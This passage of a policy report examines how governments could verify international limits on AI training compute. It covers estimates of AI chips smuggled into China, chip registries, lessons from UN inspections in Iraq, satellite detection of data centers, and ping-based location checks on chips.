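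Epoch AI's second estimate starts from sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers advertise. The method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. Epoch AI multiplies 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 by about 200 to 12,000 chips each per year, then adds an allowance for buyers who did without a middleman. Together with a similar calculation for 2025, this gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Blending this with its first estimate gives 660,000.

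The table compares Epoch AI's results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter whose analyst projected the CNAS figure forward. Ranges in parentheses are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
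| Chips, both years | | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Feldgoise and his colleagues cite an estimate of more than 450,000 chips, which is probably Epoch AI's 466,000. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three are off in the same direction.

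Trade statistics give a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 100,000 chips on that one route. The gap does not prove smuggling, because some of the servers may contain no AI chips and customs offices do not always agree on where goods came from. Still, the true total is unlikely to be near the bottom of the ranges in the table.

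Documents that name individual shipments capture very little of this. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, followed three routes for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts with obscure suppliers.
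- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has layers of owners, some of whom may have ties to China.

The first two routes add up to about $15 million, well under 1 percent of what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case alone. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem. Investigators can use such records to decide which companies to look at, but not to estimate the total.

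### Holding a chip and using it

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so a list of owners would lead an inspector interested in OpenAI to Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI now separately counts the computing power that five leading developers use, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

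Renting matters even more for export controls, because a Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips that never enter China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a report that Megaspeed and a Malaysian company, Aolani, serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Such rental was generally legal until recently, and none of the smuggling estimates includes it.

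The US licensing rule of November 19, 2026 requires the exporter to find out who will use the chips, which a sales ledger never recorded. That could eventually produce the best available record of use abroad. But the rule does not cover a data center that supplies Chinese customers with less than about 760 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used earlier, that many could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A customer could presumably also rent smaller amounts from several data centers.

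Export licenses don't reliably show who holds chips either. Some 600,000 H200s were reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong, so an inventory based on licenses would wrongly count hundreds of thousands of chips as being in Chinese data centers. Crawford also cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

### A registry of chips

A chip registry would replace the estimates with a list. Seven of the eight proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. Each chip would be listed by serial number when it left the factory, and the holder would report every later sale or move. This should be fairly easy for new chips, because so few factories make them.

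Someone would have to add chips already sold to the registry retroactively. Nvidia and its rivals should know which serial numbers went to which first buyer. Server makers should know which chips they put in which machine, and who bought it. Tracing the chips further depends on distributors and resellers, some of which may have kept poor records or closed. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect most existing chips to enter the registry through declarations that owners would have to make when an agreement took effect.

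The large cloud companies could probably do this within months, because they already manage their hardware by serial number and have little to gain from hiding it. Small lawful owners would take longer. Holders of smuggled chips would not declare them, so a registry could not locate those chips, but it would produce a list of unclaimed serial numbers. If Megaspeed's 50,000 chips did go astray, such a list could identify each of them, and any that later turned up in a repair shop or a raided warehouse could be traced to the last buyer on record. Smugglers could undermine this by faking serial numbers. Allen told Congress in *Written Testimony* that some had copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection.

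Honest mistakes would probably cause more trouble than forgery. Chips break, and owners scrap them, sell them in bulk or lose the paperwork, just as reactors used up uranium that remained in American records. If owners failed to account for 1 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 202,000 would be unclaimed. That is more than 500 times the 390 that matter under the strictest training limit, and most of them would be in landfills or forgotten in storage. To keep the number of unclaimed chips small, owners would need to prove that they had scrapped a chip, and the registry's keeper would need to compare records with them every year, as Australia does with its uranium. Owners can't go back and do this for chips they have already thrown away, so each year without a registry adds to the number of chips that nobody will be able to trace later.

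## Finding what the records do not show

A registry with gaps shows that chips are missing but not where they are, so searchers need other ways to find them. They can visit places that might hold the goods, study aerial and satellite images, check for unusual electricity use, trace orders and payments from suppliers, and interview people who know where the goods are. Most of these methods need some cooperation from whoever controls the territory. United Nations inspectors tried nearly all of them in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, while looking for weapons and dual-use industrial equipment that could have made more.

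### What Iraq declared and what it left out

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's declarations and supervise the destruction of the weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear program. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, considers such powers unlikely to be a model for later inspections.

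Even with these powers, UNSCOM did not uncover what Iraq chose to hide. It admits in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that Iraq misled it "very substantially" for the first four years. It had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and later had to revise favorable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

The deception came to light in August 1995, when Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, left for Jordan. His departure led Iraq to release a large cache of documents on its forbidden programs and make further admissions, which revealed much of what four years of inspections had missed.

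Informants can also waste a searcher's time. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group took over the search and kept receiving reports of hidden weapons. Most of these reports were scams or honest mistakes, according to UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005), and the few genuine finds were old chemical munitions made before 1990.

Equipment was easy to hide because it was easy to move. Before inspectors first arrived, Iraq took 197 pieces of glass equipment out of its main chemical weapons plant, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. But visits to sites that Iraq had not listed sometimes succeeded. At one of them, in early 1996, inspectors found a pilot plant for a missile propellant that Iraq had secretly begun developing the year before.

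### Tags, cameras and import checks

UNSCOM also had to watch equipment that Iraq could lawfully keep, such as fermenters, reactor vessels and machine tools. Every six months Iraq declared what it had and where, and the missile declarations alone ran to about 1,000 pages. Inspectors attached tamper-proof tags to equipment to keep an inventory and notice when something moved. They installed 74 cameras at 15 missile sites, aimed at equipment such as propellant mixers and engine test stands. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) lists another 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological weapons plants, with sensors to reveal tampering, and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites.

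Iraq could also keep several thousand short-range missiles as long as nobody extended their range. UNSCOM agreed to check them no more than three times a year. Each time, it could pick up to 10 percent of the tagged missiles, but it had to give Iraq the list ten days ahead and inspect them wherever Iraq chose to present them. Over more than four years, it found no forbidden changes to a tagged missile.

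In 1994 UNSCOM left Iraq's SA-2 antiaircraft missiles untagged out of respect for Iraq's security concerns. After Kamal left, Iraq admitted that it had secretly been converting SA-2s to strike ground targets, and the inspectors tagged them in 1996. UNSCOM also sent nobody to check its assumption that Iraq had declared every missile. The United Nations (1994) had warned at the start that any doubt about the first inventory would raise doubt about whether the inspectors were monitoring everything they should.

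The system worked best for new equipment. From March 1996, Iraq and its foreign suppliers gave the UN details of dual-use sales, so inspectors could compare the two accounts. They then checked the goods at the border or a customs depot, and again after installation. UNMOVIC (2006) wrote that this gave it a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not diverted the imports to weapons. A chip registry would do much the same for new chips.

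Import checks only catch goods that come by a route somebody is watching. According to a 1995 United Nations report, inspectors had to know how Iraq had bought things before they could design or test the checks. UNMOVIC (2005) eventually traced Iraq's purchases to more than 200 foreign suppliers, about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping intermediaries. Some of the suppliers did not know what their goods were for. AI chips reach China through similarly layered resale chains.

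### After the inspectors left

Monitoring in Iraq stopped twice. UNSCOM's inspectors withdrew in December 1998, and Iraq refused to let any back in for nearly four years. The inspectors also lost the control room for the missile cameras, which was in Baghdad. UNMOVIC (2004) found that from 1999 to 2002 Iraq bought parts and equipment abroad for its missile programs and used some of them in the Al Samoud 2, a missile the inspectors ruled illegal in February 2003.

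UNMOVIC notes that Iraq dropped its earlier illegal missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed such work only while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC was judging its own system, but the timing and interviews with senior Iraqis support its account. Monitoring seems to have deterred cheating with the equipment it covered, at least while inspectors were present.

When inspectors returned in November 2002, now under the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), they had to redo much of the inventory. According to a UN briefing published by the Acronym Institute, they recorded the function and contents of every building at each site that UNSCOM had inspected before 1998, and checked the old tags. They made 731 inspections at 411 sites in 16 weeks, then left just before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

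This time the equipment itself disappeared, and UNMOVIC's analysts tracked the losses by comparing postwar satellite images with what they knew of each site. By May 2005 they had examined 378 of the 411 sites and found that 109 had been at least partly stripped. All the monitored equipment was gone from 52 sites and some of it from 44, while 13 were missing only items stored outdoors. The 109 sites had held about 7,900 monitored items.

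Because the inspectors had a detailed inventory, UNMOVIC could estimate what share of each kind of equipment had gone:

| Equipment | Removed | Recorded in Iraq | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile subsystems and components | 1,453 | 1,611 | 90% |
| Machines for making missile hardware | 289 | 340 | 85% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 53 | 98 | 54% |
| Fermenters, bioreactors and similar tanks | 37 | 405 | 9% |

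UNMOVIC suggests that the biological equipment fared better because it was at smaller sites that local guards probably protected. The images could not show whether equipment was still inside undamaged buildings, or where the rest had gone. The IAEA had the same trouble at Iraq's nuclear sites. It could see from above that entire buildings had been removed (OODA Loop, *Iraqi Nuclear Gear Found in Europe*), but it could draw no conclusions without visiting the sites (UN News, *UN reports 'removal' at Iraqi nuclear sites*).

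Some of the missing equipment turned up in scrapyards. IAEA staff went to one in Rotterdam in January 2004 because a shipment of scrap metal contained uranium ore. UNMOVIC staff followed in April, after an engine of the type used in the Al Samoud 2 missile was found there. They then found 20 more engines in Jordan, Arms Control Today reports, and WORLD's *Border bombshells* lists a propellant mixer and four chemical vessels there that inspectors had tagged before the war. By September 2004, at least 42 engines had been found, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. UNMOVIC's acting chief told the Security Council that inspectors had left 326 such engines in Iraq that they had not had time to destroy, RFE/RL also reported. If all 42 came from that group, searchers had recovered about 13 percent of it.

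UNMOVIC asked Iraq's neighbors whether more of the equipment had passed through their territory. Iran said none had, and Saudi Arabia had not answered by May 2005. Nobody established who had taken the equipment. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iraqi deputy minister blamed an organized operation that targeted dual-use machines, mostly between mid-April and mid-May 2003. But some missile engines were sent to be melted down, so at least some of the looters probably wanted the metal rather than working engines.

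The tags did not prevent any of this. A tag showed where a vessel found in a Jordanian scrapyard had come from, but it did not alert anyone when the vessel was removed. UNMOVIC's spokesman told RFE/RL that the agency had only "a snapshot of what things were like" when its staff were last there. Location records start to go out of date as soon as monitoring stops, as the IAEA has since found with Iran's enriched uranium. An inventory of AI chips would probably go out of date faster, since a few people with a van can move an eight-chip server in an afternoon.

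### How small a data center can searchers find?

Unlike a crate of missile parts, a working data center uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how visible the electricity use and heat are for data centers of different sizes. The last column of the table shows how much computation each site could complete in 30 days, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of harmful amounts.

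| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost anywhere | 2.6 × 10^23 |

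The largest of these sites, with 10,000 H100s, stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is worth a closer look. A site with 1,000 chips would have the kind of cooling equipment that would suit a hospital. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

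The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to find data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With no examples between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also depend on how often the classifier flags the wrong building. One false alarm per thousand buildings would mean thousands of false alarms in the United States.

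If satellites can detect only sites of 10 MW or more, they help somewhat to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Finishing such a run in a year takes about 32,000 H100s, which would be noticeable at a single site. Satellites help little with the stricter proposals, because a site just under 10 MW could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 12 days and match GPT-5's training computation in about 77 days.

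Newer chips will make this worse because they do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW to power them, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the later mix of chips would hold around 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400.

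Electricity records can help distinguish a data center from most buildings, because it draws power steadily day and night while they use much less after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 mining sites in the United States alone. A site with only 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size business with refrigerators. Utilities also have to hand over the records, which won't include a site that generates its own power.

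Searchers would still have many known data centers to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Visiting the first group is feasible. At UNMOVIC's pace of about 6.5 inspections a day, visiting every site in the second group once would take 4 to 13 years. A larger inspectorate could go faster, but neither estimate includes sites that nobody has labeled as data centers.

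Epoch AI has carried out the most thorough public search so far. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe its method, it looks for candidate sites in news reports and existing research, then confirms them with permits, company documents and satellite images. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment in the images, then uses that figure to estimate how many chips the site could run. It located sites holding about 3 million AI chips, or 15 percent of the world's total, but traced the owners of 78 percent.

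Finding out who owns chips is much easier than finding out where they are, but the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that some sites are too obscure to turn up in any source, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's classifier did not begin to fail until sites were a tenth of that size, so a search that starts from news and documents can evidently miss sites that would be easy to recognize in a satellite image if someone knew where to look.

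### When the owner is hiding the site

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, searchers can't fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The only firm upper limit they give is the number of chips left after tracing owners, which they put at around a million. They also say there has been little research on concealment.

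Other methods can reveal some of what the records do not show. Sensors that pick up vibration may detect underground machinery, but they have to be close to it, so they can only confirm a suspicion. Internet traffic is a poor clue whether the chips are at one site or several linked ones, because they exchange most of their data within each building. A large site also needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. In Iraq, for example, Kamal's departure led to disclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten think whistleblower programs could help, but a site with 100 chips employs few people who could use one.

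*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could hide 100,000 working H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent failed. Highlander, a Chinese company, runs commercial underwater data centers off the island of Hainan. But 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing more power than any underwater capsule that outsiders have verified.

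Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be the worst problem. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many of the faults require someone to unplug a part and clean it or plug it back in. A state could install many spares instead, but they would be expensive and it would still lose time.

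Once running, the site would be hard to find. Its heat would disperse before reaching the surface, except in shallow, calm water. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the site, which usually means inside the state's territorial sea. Even then, the transformers' hum would sound similar to a ship or a wind farm.

Teague and colleagues think searchers would have a much better chance of finding the site while the state was building it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site would need. The capsules would come from large shipyards that satellites can watch, and repairs would bring ships back later. A state that finished building before anyone was watching would avoid much of the risk of being found, although searchers could look back through archived images.

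Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than underwater, because repairs there are easy and deliveries attract little notice. These sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but their construction reveals much less. Searching on land is therefore more urgent for planners than searching at sea.

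### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should mainly track chips and search for secret data centers as a supplement. They argue first that the search would fail too often. Distributed training lets a state split 100,000 chips among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide all of these sites. A government set on cheating would pay for this even if splitting up the chips raised the cost by 30 percent.

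Their second argument is that inspecting data centers would burden people whose work has nothing to do with AI. More than 80 percent of the power that data centers used in 2024 went to non-AI work, and some of the buildings run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway. Their third argument is the familiar one that few factories make advanced AI chips, fewer than 20 by their count.

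This last argument is the strongest, but it only covers new chips. For chips already sold, Scher and Thiergart would also rely on owners' declarations, backed by inspections, and then monitor the chips with cameras or on-chip features. Owners who declare nothing would still have to be tracked down. Scher and Thiergart accept that an international agreement would need both approaches, though watching data centers might be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

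Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into the registry, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. That holds only as long as nobody loses track of the chips already found. After four years away, inspectors in Iraq had to repeat much of their first inventory, even though they were returning to sites they already knew.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart urged governments to start tracking resales of H100s closely through 2025, before any agreement existed. Satellites and electricity records are likely to miss a buyer who got a few hundred chips in an unrecorded resale that year.

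## Tracking chips that have already been sold

High-precision machine tools that make car parts can also make parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges. Several Japanese and German manufacturers therefore fit them with relocation detectors. If a sensor detects that the machine has been moved, the controller will not start. The owner then has to contact the manufacturer, which asks where the machine is now and, if satisfied, supplies an unlock code or sends a technician. Manufacturers seem to fit these locks mainly because of export licensing, especially in Japan, and because they fear that one of their tools will turn up in a foreign weapons plant.

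There are few public figures on how often the locks trip or how many diversions they have stopped. An owner can lie about the new address, and a skilled technician may be able to disable the sensor before the move. But the lock needs no network connection, and the machine stays off until the owner explains the move.

Proposals for tracking AI chips rely on timed messages, because many of the chips have a secret key and a network connection. AI chips have no motion sensor, and software cannot add one.

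### How a timed message limits the distance

Ping-based location verification uses the speed of light to calculate the farthest a chip could be from a given server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the starting point for much of the later work. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which stands at a known location and which the checker trusts, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
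2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so light needs 17.3 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip less than 17 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, regardless of its owner's paperwork.

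That does not rule out all of China, however. The southern tip of Hainan, an island with commercial data centers, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal could make the round trip in a little over 13 milliseconds. To exclude Hainan, the checker must either require a faster reply or assume that the signal traveled through ordinary optical fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In fiber, the round trip takes about 20 milliseconds. Microwave links are faster than fiber, so the assumption is not entirely safe.

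A slow reply says little about a chip's location, because it may come from Shenzhen or from a busy data center next door to the server. Checkers can narrow the location by using several servers, since the reply time to each one limits the chip to a circle around that server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does this for customers who want to check where a rented chip is, and rejects any claimed location outside the overlap of the circles. It also shows that the servers' own locations need checking. Of 169 measuring points that responded, one returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, because its operator had reported the location wrongly.

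GPS can locate a device to within about 3 meters, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and IAPS reports that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that rely on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers are also easy to manipulate and usually require an antenna on the chip. Measuring how long signals take to travel to and from a chip is much less precise, locating it to within 10 to 1,000 km, but a chip can't appear closer than it is because no signal travels faster than light.

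The system would also be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest server cost is about the price of 400 chips at $31,000 each.

### How far a smuggler could move a chip unnoticed

An honest chip does not always reply at the same speed. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, explain that each reply passes through the operator's software, the network card and the internet, all of which add irregular delays. The checker therefore has to accept some slow replies, and a smuggler can take advantage of that. If he moves the chip and connects it to its old site by a direct fiber line, the reply may still arrive in time. The distance he can hide is roughly:

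hidden distance = speed of light in fiber × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

Each extra millisecond that a ping check allows for a reply lets a smuggler move a chip about 100 km undetected. If a chip near Singapore can reply in 3 milliseconds and the checker accepts anything up to 10, the smuggler could move it about 700 km, which is not far enough to reach China. From Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, 1.4 extra milliseconds would be enough. Ping checks therefore work best in countries far from the forbidden territory, and poorly in Vietnam, which smugglers have already used as a route.

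Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the allowance by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that replies bypass the operator's computer and go to a nearby base station. In their simulation, replies over ordinary 5G took between 27 and 57 milliseconds. A low-latency service cut the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, and every attempt to relay replies from 300 km away failed. With ordinary 5G, the smuggler had to be 2,000 km away before every attempt failed. The radio would have to be installed at the factory, so the design can't be used to track chips already sold.

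A tighter time limit also causes more false alarms. If the checker sets it so that 99.9 percent of honest replies pass, and checks a million chips every hour, about 1,000 honest chips will fail each hour. Rajaraman and colleagues suggest flagging a chip only if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks, which they calculate would happen to an honest chip about once in a million periods of that length. With hourly checks, a million honest chips would then produce roughly one false flag every six weeks. This assumes that failures are independent, but a network fault could make a whole data center fail at once. The rule would also let a smuggler's relay that failed only occasionally run for some weeks before anyone investigated.

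### Which chips an update could reach

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents the case that chips already in use need only new firmware to verify their location. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. By one IAPS estimate, the system could be running in as little as six months. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, using servers rented from Google as landmarks.

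Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. The H100 appears to have a safeguard against reinstalling old firmware, but they think it is probably too weak. If it fails, an operator could install the update for an inspection and remove it afterward, so reliable tracking could require new chips. They estimate that ping-based tracking would take two to four years to develop.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of holder. An update may be enough to get a signed reply from a holder who cooperates, but against one who tampers with the firmware, it is only as secure as the protections the maker built in at the factory. An update cannot fully supply those protections if they are missing.

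Feldgoise and his colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) weigh the same choice in their October 2026 report on chip tracking. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), the CSET report compares three places where the chip could sign its replies. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. Signing in hardware is the most secure but cannot cover chips already in the field. The CSET report recommends firmware as the compromise.

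Even the firmware route does not cover every chip, because the signing key it relies on is part of Nvidia's confidential computing feature, which shields a customer's data from whoever runs the data center. Nvidia brought the feature to market with the H100 generation, so the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips have it, but the older A100 does not have it in the same form. R Street Institute notes that some other export-controlled chips also lack it.

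The A100 is among the chips that are hardest to track by update, and despite its age it is also among the most useful for evading the strictest training limits. Rahman found that the 80-gigabyte version was often the best choice for a developer training a model in secret across many small sites, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed.

Nvidia can write the update, but the company running the data center has to install it. Large cloud companies would probably comply, but the owner of a smuggled H200 would have no reason to unless the chip stopped working without the update. Planners have to assume that the holders who matter most for export enforcement will refuse.

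### Identifying a chip without its key

A skilled attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and leave a decoy to answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) therefore tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies from chip to chip. The server changes the race each time by sending a new starting number, or seed, so the holder can't replay an old result.

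They rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the program 10 times on each with two different seeds. They used eight runs to register each chip and the other two to test whether they could recognize it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised that to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

The test is encouraging for retrofits because it needed only software and worked on chips already in a commercial data center. But picking one chip out of 24 is far easier than picking one out of millions, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips heat up, age or are moved. They propose registering chips before sale. Chips already sold would have to be registered while their holders were still cooperating, which is too late for smuggled chips.

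Timing is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 1 percent would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty. That is enough to hide a fiber relay of about 2,900 km, farther than Singapore to Shenzhen. For now, the fingerprint could help confirm which chip answered, but it is too slow to show where the chip is.

### What a silent chip means

A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage or in a data center that its owner deliberately keeps off the internet. IAPS lists chips that have stopped replying among those worth investigating, along with chips that have never reported. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method works only once somebody has installed and connected a chip, so a chip stolen on the way to the customer would never reply.

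Chips that break also stop reporting. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of the world's 20 million or so AI chips would fail and stop reporting every year. That is more than 200 times the 390 H100s that matter under the strictest training limit, so missing reports alone cannot show whether anyone is breaking such a limit.

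Comparing each holder's losses with the normal rate is more useful than investigating individual chips that stop replying. A company with 2,000 chips can expect to lose about nine a year, so if 500 stop replying in the same month, an inspector should visit. A fire or a broken network link could be responsible, but the company should be able to prove that quickly.

Mobile phone networks can compare a phone's identification number with a list of stolen phones before connecting it. This check works because a phone is not much use without a network. But an AI chip can train a model without any outside connection, so its holder can keep using it offline.

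The table sets out what an update would achieve for the main groups of chips already in use.

| Chips | Can an update make them reply? | Other ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and Blackwell chips whose holders cooperate | Yes, while the chips are online | Inspection if a reply is late or missing |
| A100s and other chips without a suitable key | Not securely | Inspection, or asking for a chip by serial number |
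| Chips in data centers that stay offline | No | On-site audit |
| Smuggled chips | Only if the holder installs it | Searches, informants and a list of unclaimed serial numbers |

An update would therefore mostly help monitor chips whose location is already roughly known. Like the tags in Iraq, it would help only from the day it was installed, so it could detect a lawful chip leaving Malaysia next year but could not find one that left last year.

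### Comparing pings with inspections

The CSET team judged five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings, GPS and network-based methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

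The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on a suspicion, and says pings have serious limitations.

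That result is a strong reason to try pings first, but it compares methods per dollar, and a very cheap method can come out ahead while missing most of the chips a planner wants to find. The success of a limit on AI development depends on how many chips remain unfound, so the expensive method may still be worth paying for.

Inspectors can also be deceived. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and make sure the equipment runs. A signed reply from a running chip would be better evidence than a sticker, since a dummy has no key to sign with. Inspectors could use the same signing feature even where a site's network is too slow or irregular for timing.

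Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which BIS picks a chip by serial number and gives the holder 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy or consulate. Staff would check and return it. This would work for an A100 as well as a Blackwell chip, without any update, but BIS would need a registry to pick from.

Checking a small random sample of chips can reveal a large diversion. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, the number Nvidia could not account for, really were missing, a random check of five would have had about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, it would take about 230 checks to have the same chance.

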